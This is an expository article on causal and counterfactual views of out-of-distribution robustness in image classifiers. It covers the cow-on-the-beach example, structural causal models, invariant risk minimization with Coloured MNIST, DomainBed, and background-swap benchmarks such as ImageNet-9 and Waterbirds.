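# Counterfactual and causal formulations of out-of-distribution robustness in image classifiers

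## What it means to ask how a classifier would do in another context

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "pneumonia". Most are neural networks. Engineers train a network by adjusting its parameters until its labels match the ones people gave to a large set of example pictures. The network then usually does well on new pictures of the same kind, but it often does worse on pictures from another country, another hospital or another make of camera. A difference between the training data and the data the classifier is later used on is called a distribution shift. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from a distribution other than the training one, and a classifier is robust to a shift if it stays as accurate after the shift as before.

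Many researchers treat robustness as a causal question, asking whether the classifier would have given the same answer if the background, colour or scanner had been different but the object had stayed the same. The context is everything in an image that should not decide the label, and core features are the properties of the object that should. The question can be asked about average results or about individual images, and a classifier can pass on average but fail on individual images.

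### The cow on the beach

The usual example, a cow on a beach, comes from the opening figure of a study of wildlife cameras, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). The figure shows the labels that Clarifai, a commercial image-tagging service, gave to three photographs of cows. The service labelled cows on a pasture "cow" and "pasture", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The third photograph, also by the water, was labelled "mammal" but not "cow". The three photographs were only an illustration and don't show how often the service fails.

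Beery and colleagues used camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement, so each camera photographs the same background repeatedly. Their dataset had 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, sorted into 15 classes such as "coyote" and "bird". They trained a standard network on images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken on other days at those ten and on images from nine new locations. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each image to a box around the animal reduced these rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double. Training on more images from the same locations hardly helped. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the images per location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Finding the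 animal generalized to new locations much better than classifying it. Detectors that could use the whole burst of frames from one trigger scored about 85% on a standard precision measure at both old and new locations.

We can infer less about backgrounds from these numbers than the beach picture suggests. A new location brings new vegetation, but also new light, often another type of camera and a different local mix of species. Beery and colleagues found that the overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets and thought it an unlikely cause of the loss. The effects of the other changes were not separated. Cropping removes most of the scenery but did not reduce the relative loss, which suggests that scenery explains only part of it.

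Camera-trap classifiers still lose accuracy in new places, though the size of the loss varies. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) report that a version of CLIP, a widely used model that links images with text, scored 84.77% on African camera-trap images and 16.17% on American ones after training on the African images. The animals differ between the two continents as well as the landscapes, so the drop does not measure background dependence either. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) adapted an openly released model to British wildlife and reached about 90% on 20,212 images that came from volunteers and were not part of the training archive. Systems of this kind first locate the animal and then classify the cropped image. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) still concludes that almost any model will lose some accuracy at a site with new cameras and new vegetation.

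Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) added camels to the cow-on-the-beach example in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, a year after the original appeared. They asked readers to imagine a training set in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. A network trained on it misclassifies cows on sandy beaches because it has learned to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. They called this a "thought experiment", but some later retellings omit that label. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), for example, credits the example to Beery and colleagues and describes the failure as something found after training.

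Imaginary or not, the example shows why ordinary training gives no protection. That training is empirical risk minimization (ERM): choose the classifier *f* that makes the average error on the training data,

(1/*n*) Σ loss(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*),

as small as possible, where *xᵢ* is the *i*-th picture and *yᵢ* its label. Nothing in the formula separates the animal from the ground under it. If grass goes with cows in nine pictures out of ten, the rule "green means cow" already gets nine out of ten right, and ERM favours shape over colour only so far as shape lowers the average error further.

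Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut: it does well on test pictures from the training distribution and fails on others. The word also refers to the feature the rule uses, in this case the grass, which many authors call a spurious feature. In their smallest demonstration, the training images always show stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network trained on these images labels new ones with the same layout correctly, but does no better than guessing when the shapes can appear anywhere. At least three rules fit the training data, one based on shape, one on position and one on the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). No number of test images with the same layout can show which of the three the network uses.

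### A causal model of a photograph

A test has to change the context and leave the object alone, and to say what that means one needs an account of how the picture came about. The usual tool is a structural causal model (SCM). As Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, an SCM has a set of variables to explain, a set of noise terms that stand for everything outside the model, a probability distribution over the noise terms, and one function per variable that computes its value from its direct causes and its noise. For a photograph of a cow or a camel, a small SCM could run as follows:

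- place: *P* = *f_P*(*U_P*)
- animal: *A* = *f_A*(*P*, *U_A*)
- background: *B* = *f_B*(*P*, *U_B*)
- image: *X* = *f_X*(*A*, *B*, *U_X*)
- label: *Y* = *f_Y*(*A*, *U_Y*)

The *U*s are noise terms, assumed to be independent of one another. *U_X*, for instance, covers the animal's pose and coat, the light and the camera angle. The place influences both the animal and the background, since an Alpine valley makes both cows and grass likely. Cows and grass occur together only for this reason, and neither causes the other. The classifier adds one more equation, prediction = *h*(*X*). The background can therefore affect the prediction through the image, but it has no effect on the label.

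Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) use a different causal model in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*. It includes the task, the objects of interest, the weather and lighting, distracting objects, the sensor, and a rendering step such as file compression. In this model the label depends on the task and the finished image, whereas in the cow model it depends on the animal. Whether images cause labels is a separate dispute.

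The direction of the arrows also matters for learning. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) call a prediction causal if it goes from cause to effect and anticausal if it goes from effect to cause. In the cow model, the animal produces the image, so identifying the animal from the image is anticausal, as is their example of using a handwritten digit to infer which digit the writer intended.

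An intervention sets a variable by force. The notation do(*B* = sand) means: strike out the function *f_B*, put the constant "sand" in its place and leave all the other functions as they were. The mix of places and the mix of animals stay the same, because nothing runs from the background back to them. This is quite different from picking out the photographs that happen to show sand. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common and that 90% of each stand on their usual ground. Among the photographs with sand, only one in ten shows a cow. After do(*B* = sand), half of them do:

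P(*A* = cow | *B* = sand) = 0.1, but P(*A* = cow | do(*B* = sand)) = 0.5.

*An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) describes a line of work that treats distribution shifts as interventions in an underlying causal model. If that is right, most of the mechanisms stay the same after a shift and only a few need relearning. Drenkow and colleagues use the same idea for testing, with "soft" interventions that give a variable a new distribution instead of setting it to a constant. For instance, one can test a street-sign classifier on a world in which snow is common. On this view, moving from one camera trap to another combines interventions on the place, the background and the sensor.

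A narrower test alters only the background, so any loss of accuracy must come from that change. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports such a test on a diffusion classifier, which adds noise to a picture and picks the label under which an image generator best removes that noise. The diffusion classifier's accuracy was 91.43% on unaltered pictures, 76.76% after changes to the background's colour and 72.38% after changes to its texture. A baseline classifier scored 92.00% and 90.10%, respectively, on the same altered pictures. Heavy dependence on the background is therefore a property of particular models rather than of image classifiers in general.

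An intervention that sets the ground to sand gives a population of pictures, with the animals, poses and light drawn afresh. A counterfactual is about how a single picture would have looked if the same cow, in the same pose and at the same moment, had been on sand. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) sets out the standard three-step method for computing counterfactuals for images.

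1. Abduction: infer the noise terms from the picture at hand, that is, the pose, the coat, the light and whatever else made this picture come out as it did.
2. Action: set the background to sand, as in any intervention.
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream of the background with the inferred noise terms still in place. The result is a new image, to which one can apply the classifier.

Suppose a pixel's brightness is *g*(*B*) + *u*, where *u* is noise, *g*(grass) = 0.3 and *g*(sand) = 0.7. The photograph shows grass, and the pixel has brightness 0.35, so abduction gives *u* = 0.05. The action changes the background to sand, which raises *g*(*B*) to 0.7, and the prediction is 0.75. Keeping *u* gives the brightness this pixel would have had if the same photograph had shown sand, whereas a fresh draw of *u* would give the brightness of a pixel in some sandy picture. *A Causal Framework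 for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that without the abduction step the procedure answers questions about interventions, and without the action step it answers questions about association.

Abduction is difficult in a real photograph. Some of the green on a cow's flank may be light reflected from the grass, and some may be mud. Only the reflected light should disappear if the cow were standing on sand, but it may be impossible to tell the two apart from the photograph. In that case the answer depends on the assumed function *f_X*, and two people with different assumptions will compute different counterfactual images.

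### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of this theory, sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018): association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). Association questions concern what we can infer from one observation about another, intervention questions concern what happens if we act, and counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a given case had things been different. Pearl holds that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, and a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues makes a version of this claim precise.

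Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented drug. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease, and only resistant patients have high blood pressure. Doctors give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. In this population, 74% of those who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not, which makes the drug look helpful even though it does harm on average. If everyone had to take it, 25% would survive, and if nobody could, 40% would. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, it would have saved about 2%. No experiment could have measured that last figure directly, because those patients could not be given the drug after they had died.

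Suppose the cows and camels, still in equal numbers and with 90% on their usual ground, appear in ten poses, each equally common for every combination of species and ground. We can then compare three classifiers. The background-reader labels every image with grass "cow" and every image with sand "camel". The shape-reader ignores the ground and misclassifies one pose, say a lying animal seen from behind. The patchwork classifier misclassifies that pose only on grass, and on sand it misclassifies a different pose, say an animal with its head down.

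| | Accuracy on photographs as they come | Accuracy with the ground set at random | Predictions that change if the same animal is moved to the other ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background-reader | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| Shape-reader | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Patchwork classifier | 90% | 90% | 20% |

The columns correspond, in order, to Pearl's levels. All three classifiers look equally good on the unaltered photographs. When the ground is set at random, the background-reader is right only by chance. This test doesn't separate the shape-reader from the patchwork classifier, whose accuracy is 90% on grass, on sand and on any mixture of the two. Yet the patchwork classifier's answer changes between grass and sand for animals that are lying down or have their heads down, which make up 20% of the total.

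Let *e* be the classifier's error rate with the ground set to grass and *e′* its error rate with the ground set to sand. With only two labels, moving an animal from one ground to the other changes the prediction exactly when the classifier gets one version right and the other wrong. The share of such animals can be anything from |*e* − *e′*| to *e* + *e′*, as long as that sum is no more than 1. If both error rates are 10%, the range is 0 to 20%, with the shape-reader at 0 and the patchwork classifier at 20%. Average accuracy on each ground can't narrow this range, however many animals are tested, so one has to test the same animals on both grounds.

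The background-reader's failure can be found without an experiment, by looking at the cows that already stand on sand, all of which it gets wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of label and context where it does worst, is zero. This check is useful in practice, but it isolates the effect of the sand only if the cows on sand are otherwise like the cows on grass. The made-up poses guarantee this, but photographs from beaches may also have harsher light and more distant animals. Setting those differences aside requires a causal assumption, and to that extent Pearl seems right in his stronger claim that the problem of robustness "requires a causal model of the environment", though whether the classifier itself must contain such a model is a separate question. The patchwork classifier passes even the worst-group check, with 90% accuracy in all four combinations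 of animal and ground.

The patchwork classifier in its pure form is probably just a philosopher's invention, but milder cases do turn up in data. *Noise or Signal* (2020), a study of backgrounds in object recognition, identifies pictures that a network classifies correctly when shown only the object but misclassifies when shown the whole picture, giving it the same label it gives the background alone. These made up about 3% of the predictions of a network trained on ordinary pictures. The evidence suggests that the original background caused these mistakes, and an overall accuracy score doesn't show which pictures were affected.

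Training can also make a classifier's predictions more robust to edited images while barely changing its accuracy on ordinary ones. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) reports both accuracy on photographs of celebrities' faces and "flip resistance", a measure of how well predictions hold up when an optimizer edits the faces to change those predictions. Adding edited faces to the training data made the predictions much harder to flip, but accuracy on the ordinary photographs rose only from 86.10% to 86.29% for one classifier and from 74.36% to 75.39% for another.

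Writers sometimes conflate the two readings. In *Generalization in neural networks*, Rohlfs (2022) uses "counterfactual image" for a picture of a lion on a city block, which some popular models misclassify. The error shows that a model fails on an unusual combination of animal and background. Testing whether the street caused the error would also require a picture of the same lion on the savanna.

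A classifier is in one respect easier to study than a patient, because anyone can run it on two pictures and compare the answers, whereas a patient either took the drug or did not. The difficulty is getting a second picture that shows the same object in another context. A photographer can stage it by moving the object to another setting. A researcher can select it from existing photographs, but a cow photographed on a beach will be a different cow, so only averages can be compared. Software can cut the object out and paste it onto another background, which leaves the object's pixels unchanged even where the new light should have altered them. A generative model can compute the whole picture anew, including light and shadows, but the answer is then only as good as the model's rendering of how the new setting changes the object's appearance.

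## Coloured digits and invariant risk minimization

Making a second picture of the same object in another setting is laborious. It is easier to collect training pictures from several sources and look at what differs between the sources. If cows stand on grass more often in one country than in another, but look the same in both, then moving between the countries has roughly the same effect as intervening on the background. Each source is called an environment or, in much of this literature, a domain.

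### Causes and stable predictions

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical method. Pick a target variable *Y*. The distribution of *Y* given all of its direct causes stays the same under interventions on the other variables, provided that nobody interferes with *Y* itself. If *S* is the set of direct causes, then in every environment *e*

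*Yᵉ* = *g*(*X_Sᵉ*, *εᵉ*),

where the function *g* and the distribution of the noise *ε* never change and the noise is independent of the causes. The causes themselves may follow any distribution at all.

The method, invariant causal prediction, reverses this reasoning. It tests whether each possible set of predictors has the same relation to *Y* in every environment, and keeps only the variables that belong to every set that passes. The true causes should form one of the passing sets, so a variable that belongs to all the passing sets is a cause. In gene-knockout experiments, for example, the activity of a certain gene varied more in the experiments with a knockout than in those without, but the difference was no longer significant once the statisticians took the activity of a second gene into account. The second gene is therefore a plausible cause of the first gene's activity. The method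 doesn't require knowing which variables the interventions acted on. If the environments turn out to be identical, it has no differences to use and will generally name no causes, as it should.

This scheme doesn't work for photographs, because the causal variables are things like animals and places rather than individual pixels, and nobody can test every subset of a hundred thousand pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed learning the relevant variables together with the prediction rule, an approach they called invariant risk minimization (IRM).

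### One classifier for every environment

The smallest example in *Invariant Risk Minimization* is a chain of three numbers. *X₁* is random with variance σ², *Y* is *X₁* plus noise of variance σ², and *X₂* is *Y* plus noise of variance 1. So *X₁* is a cause of *Y* and *X₂* is an effect. Suppose σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. When predicting *Y* from *X₁* alone, the best coefficient is 1 in both environments. With *X₁* and *X₂* together, the best coefficient on *X₂* is σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Using *X₂* makes the predictions much more accurate in both, so ordinary training (ERM) gives it a large weight. But if someone sets *X₂* to a million, *Y* does not change, and the prediction is off by more than 900,000.

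IRM splits the classifier into a part Φ that turns the picture into features and a part *w* that turns the features into a prediction. Writing *Rᵉ* for the average loss in environment *e*, the task is to

minimize Σₑ *Rᵉ*(*w* ∘ Φ), subject to *w* being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.

For the usual loss functions, the constraint means that among pictures with the same features, the average label is the same in each environment. Suppose cows and camels are equally common in two countries. In the first, 80% of cows stand on grass and 80% of camels do not; in the second, both figures are 90%. If Φ keeps only the background, a green picture shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second, so no single *w* is best in both. If Φ keeps only the animal's shape, the same *w* is best in both. The constraint should therefore exclude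 the background even if nobody has identified it as a shortcut.

Arjovsky and colleagues consider every intervention that leaves the expected label given its causes unchanged and keeps the label's noise within bounds. They state that a predictor is invariant across all the resulting environments exactly when it uses only the direct causes of the label, and that such a predictor also has the lowest worst-case error. The training data cover only a few of these environments. For linear models, they prove that invariance across enough sufficiently varied training environments implies invariance across all environments, with the number required growing with the number of input dimensions. They have no such theorem for neural networks, but observe that two environments often sufficed in experiments.

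Solving the constrained problem exactly would mean finding the best *w* for every environment at every step of training. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes *w* at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

Σₑ [ *Rᵉ*(Φ) + λ · (slope of *Rᵉ*(*w* · Φ) in *w*, at *w* = 1)² ].

The slope shows whether multiplying all of the network's scores by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the scores there are too close to zero or too far from it. λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

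### Coloured MNIST

To test the method, Arjovsky and colleagues altered MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each image red or green according to its final label, but gave the wrong colour to 20% of images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. So the digit influences the label, and the label influences the colour. The environments differ only in how software assigns the colour, which makes them actual interventions.

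The shape of the digit predicts the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour predicts it 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, or 85% on average, but 10% of the time at test.

| | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Rule using colour only | 85% | 10% |
| Rule using shape only | 75% | 75% |
| Network trained with ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
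| Network trained with IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

No rule based on shape and colour can exceed 85% accuracy on the two training environments together, so the ERM network had probably memorized some individual images as well. Training for the worst environment instead of the average would not have helped, because even in the training environment where colour is less reliable, it predicts the label correctly 80% of the time, compared with 75% for shape.

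The penalty can change the ranking of the two rules. A colour rule with 85% confidence is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. With logistic loss, its slopes are +0.087 and −0.087, and their squares add up to 0.015. A shape rule with 75% confidence has a slope of zero in both environments, but its loss, summed over the environments, is 0.28 higher. The shape rule therefore has a lower IRM objective than the colour shortcut only when λ exceeds about 19.

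The result therefore depends a good deal on the choice of λ and the other settings. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the original experiment tried random settings for IRM and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. The 66.9% accuracy shows that a good setting exists, but someone without the test images might not have found it. Someone who already knew that colour was the shortcut would have done better to remove the colour.

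The flipped labels also matter, because without them shape would predict the label perfectly and colour would add nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which two invented students conclude that ERM has a good chance of working when human annotators label pictures almost deterministically. *Understanding Domain Generalization*, a later analysis, found that label noise makes ERM rely more on shortcuts. Specialized methods resisted this effect in synthetic experiments but did not necessarily outperform ERM on real benchmarks. Few photo datasets have a quarter of their labels wrong, so Coloured MNIST is an unusually hard case for ERM.

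### How a shortcut can pass as invariant

Kamath and colleagues reduced the problem to two bits, shape and colour, each +1 or −1, like the label. They then made shape the stronger signal. It agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. This version should be easier for IRM than the original task.

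Let *a* be the classifier's score when shape and colour both point to +1, and *b* its score when shape points to +1 and colour to −1. In the mirror-image cases the scores are −*a* and −*b*. With squared error, the penalty is zero in both environments if two equations hold, one of which works out as

(*a* − *b*)(0.8(*a* + *b*) − 1) = 0.

One solution is *a* = *b*, where colour makes no difference. But the equation also holds when *a* + *b* = 1.25, and the scores *a* = 0.956 and *b* = 0.294 satisfy the other equation too. These scores are slightly too high where colour agrees with shape and too low where it disagrees, but the two errors cancel because the penalty tests only one multiplier for all scores. The exact constraint would rule this solution out, because it compares scores with labels separately for each score. The practical version selects it because its training loss is lower than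 that of the pure shape rule (*a* = *b* = 0.8). ERM gives *a* = 0.938 and *b* = 0.446, so it depends on colour less than IRM does.

When colour then agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the loss is 0.18 for the shape rule, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for practical IRM. Adding training environments can't remove the false solution, because the same two equations apply to all of them. However, environments in which colour is nearly useless would give the shape rule the lower training loss. All three classifiers give the same yes-or-no answers in this example, so the higher losses come only from their confidence. When real networks were trained on digits with these proportions, IRM did about as badly as ERM, and with the original proportions it did clearly better.

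The exact version can also fail when there are many shortcuts and few environments, as Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) argued in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. To illustrate their argument, suppose a picture has two context features, greenness and brightness, with equal and independent noise. For cows they average 2 and 1 in one country, and 1 and 2 in the other. For camels they average −2 and −1 in the first country, and −1 and −2 in the second. Each feature alone has an unstable relation to the label, but their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both countries. The best classifier on the sum is therefore the same in both, so the sum meets IRM's invariance requirement, and using it lowers the loss. In a third country where the signs are reversed, that classifier would be wrong most of the time.

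For linear models, barring degenerate cases, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than context dimensions. Otherwise, its best solution uses the context. Coloured MNIST, with two environments and one shortcut, is the smallest case that meets this condition. A photograph's context can vary in far more ways than most datasets have environments.

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that discards the context in pictures close to the training environments and uses it in all others. Almost all training pictures fall into the first group, so the predictor's penalty is tiny and it looks nearly ideal. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like ERM on almost every picture. Similar results hold for several of IRM's successors, including one that penalizes differences in loss between environments. These results prove that such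 predictors exist and do well on the objective, but not that training will find them. Still, Galstyan (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, found that many algorithms learned features that were invariant across the training environments but not on unseen ones, so something similar seems to happen in practice.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had co-written the IRM paper, ran the comparison that did most to dampen enthusiasm for the method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a test bench with seven image datasets and nine training methods. For each dataset, they held out one environment, trained on the others and tried 20 random settings per method. They repeated the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. When they chose settings by accuracy on images set aside from the training environments, ERM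 averaged 67.0% on the held-out environments, IRM 66.0% and the best method 67.2%. On the camera-trap images from Beery and colleagues, ERM scored 47.2% and IRM 47.9%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a strong ERM baseline. For the photographs, they used a large pretrained network and altered the training images with random crops, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey. They describe such alterations as a way of removing features, so the baseline already had some invariance built in by hand. They did not alter the digits in this way.

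On Coloured MNIST, ERM scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%, averaged over three choices of the held-out environment. If the held-out environment is one of the two ordinary ones, the training data mix ordinary and reversed colours, so colour is nearly useless and a shape rule gets 75%. If the reversed environment is held out, a colour rule gets 10%. Averaging 75%, 75% and 10% gives 53.3%, close to what both methods scored. This suggests that IRM relied on colour when the reversed environment was held out, the one case where it was supposed to help.

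The way settings were chosen explains this well enough. On held-out images from the training environments, a colour rule scores 85% and a shape rule 75%, so choosing settings by accuracy on those images discards the networks in which the penalty worked. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using images from the test environment instead, IRM's accuracy rose to 70.2% and ERM's to 58.5%. They rightly do not regard this as a valid benchmark, because the methods are meant to work without test images. They recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings.

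### Do the benchmarks test for shortcuts?

In DomainBed's other six datasets, unlike in Coloured MNIST, a change of domain (from photographs to cartoons, for example) alters what the images look like but probably not how image and label are related. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted this difference themselves. If no shortcut reverses between domains, a method that removes shortcuts offers no advantage.

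Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, made this into a general defence of such methods. On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also have higher OOD accuracy, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". They argue that a benchmark with this pattern can't measure reliance on harmful shortcuts. The reason can be seen in Coloured MNIST, where a classifier that follows colour on a share *t* of the images and shape on the rest has an accuracy of 75 + 10*t* per cent in training and 75 − 65*t* per cent at test. Each point gained in training therefore lowers test accuracy by 6.5 points. If colour at test still agreed with the label 78% of the time, test accuracy would instead be 75 + 3*t* per cent, and the classifier most dependent on colour would look the most robust.

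Many well-known datasets fail this standard. The audit covered image datasets from DomainBed and a second collection, WILDS, and found the pattern in many of them, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). The article contrasts them with X-rays of collapsed lungs, which often show a chest tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss patients who have not yet been treated. The later conference version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building better tests.

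Accuracy on new data can rise with accuracy in training conditions overall, yet fall on some groups of images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for such groups of related images. They report that in some benchmarks, more than half of the test images belong to a subset on which higher accuracy in training conditions goes with lower accuracy on the new data. Because they searched for exactly such subsets, the size of the subsets doesn't show how often a classifier in use would meet such images, but the finding undercuts the view that harmful shortcuts are rare.

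The defence works against the claim that DomainBed showed invariance methods to be useless. It is weaker for IRM in particular, because the shortcut in Coloured MNIST does reverse, and IRM clearly beat ERM there only with information from the test environment. ERM is a good choice when a benchmark resembles the shift a classifier will face and no shortcut reverses.

### Invariance methods in 2026

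Work on invariance continues, including outside image classification. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) uses an IRM-style penalty to train a model that generates counterfactual outcomes. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng et al. (2026) apply a related technique to language models that learn to reason from the output of other models. This technique aligns the directions in which different environments would change the network's parameters.

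All the older methods need data already sorted into environments, or at least a recorded variable that tracks the shifts. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, try to avoid this requirement by creating artificial environments from a single dataset, giving more weight to cases with certain predicted values. If the noise in the target is independent of what the causes predict, the correct causal function has the same average squared error at every predicted value, so the reweighting leaves its error unchanged. A penalty can then target functions whose error does change. Other functions may also pass this check, and singling out the causal one requires a further assumption. The assumed causal mechanism also cannot be tested on one dataset alone. Yang and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on measurements of cells with altered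 genes. Whether it would help classify images of cows on beaches is an open question.

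## Objects pasted onto other backgrounds

Invariance methods must infer from several environments which features belong to the context. This inference is often unnecessary for photographs, because people already know that the background is context and software can replace it. The simplest direct intervention on the background is to cut an object out of one picture and paste it into another, which requires only one source of images and a way to find the object's outline.

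### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Kai Xiao and three colleagues built the ImageNet-9 test for *Noise or Signal*. They took 370 narrow classes from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and merged them into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They kept pictures annotated with exactly one box around an object and used an algorithm called GrabCut to trace the object's outline. They removed the object from the background by covering the box with copies of a strip from elsewhere in the same picture. They didn't use a neural network to fill the box because it might have learned to fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

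The pieces can be combined into several test sets, each with 450 images per class. The last column gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard network, trained on unaltered pictures of the nine classes. Random guessing would be 11% accurate.

| Test set | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged | 96.3% |
| Only-BG-T | covered with background | unchanged | 43.6% |
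| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged | 55.8% |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from another picture of the same class | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a picture of a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from a picture of the next class on the list | 71.2% |

The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand, here 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 points. Both sets show the same objects on backgrounds from other images, but only Mixed-Same backgrounds are typical of the object's class and so carry information about it. The gap ranged from 12.6 to 22.0 points for five networks trained on the nine classes, and from 6.0 to 13.6 points for five trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the ImageNet-trained networks depended less on backgrounds. Training on narrower classes reduced the gap by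 only 2.3 points, and adding more images hardly changed it.

The gap is a difference between two averages, so the bounds from the cow-and-camel example apply. With error rates of 10.1% and 24.4%, between 14.3% and 34.5% of the objects could switch between right and wrong. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of how classifiers use visual cues, instead compares the two versions of each object and keeps only pairs in which the object has the same pixels, position and scale.

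Networks trained only on backgrounds classified 40 to 50% of ordinary images correctly. Some of the signal in these backgrounds comes from the object, because the size of the box covering it gives a rough idea of the object's size. A network trained only on objects against black still classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most harmful background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. The worst insect backgrounds made it classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects. These are worst cases from a large pool of backgrounds, so they don't measure how often a classifier would fail in use.

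Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet also scored higher on all of these test sets, including the background-only ones. They had learned more about backgrounds, yet misleading backgrounds hurt them less. The gap between accuracy on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand was 13.6 points for the weakest of the five ImageNet-trained networks and 7.8 for the strongest, though it did not shrink steadily in between. Evidently a classifier can learn what backgrounds predict and still rely on the object when there is one. Training on Mixed-Rand images removed the gap, with 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand, but accuracy on the original pictures fell from 86.0% to 73.2%.

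### Waterbirds

ImageNet-9 measures a dependence that networks picked up from ordinary photographs. Waterbirds, a dataset by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead plants a shortcut of known strength in the training data. The birds come from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with an outline for each bird, and the backgrounds from Places, a collection of scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds and all others as landbirds. Software pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto oceans or lakes and 95% of the landbirds onto forests, and gave the rest the opposite background. That makes four groups among the 4,795 training images:

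- 3,498 landbirds on land
- 184 landbirds on water
- 1,057 waterbirds on water
- 56 waterbirds on land

In the validation and test images, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a causal reading of the natural situation behind this dataset, in which a bird's characteristics, such as its build and abilities, determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird. In the dataset, the software chose the background according to the label, so the causal arrow runs from label to background, as it ran from label to colour in Coloured MNIST. In both cases, changing the background does not change the type of bird. The survey adds that whether the background is a shortcut depends on the task. If the task were to sort pictures by habitat, the bird's features would be the shortcut.

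Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Where ERM minimizes the average loss over all images, group DRO looks for the parameters θ that

minimize max over groups *g* of (average loss of θ on group *g*).

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each batch it raises the weights of groups with high losses, then updates the network in proportion to those weights. The average loss on any mixture of the four groups can't exceed the loss on the worst group. A low worst-group loss therefore protects against any change in how often each bird appears on each background, including random assignment of backgrounds. It doesn't protect against a new kind of background, such as a desert. The method needs no group labels at test time, but it needs one for every training image, so a person has to say in advance which feature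 is the shortcut.

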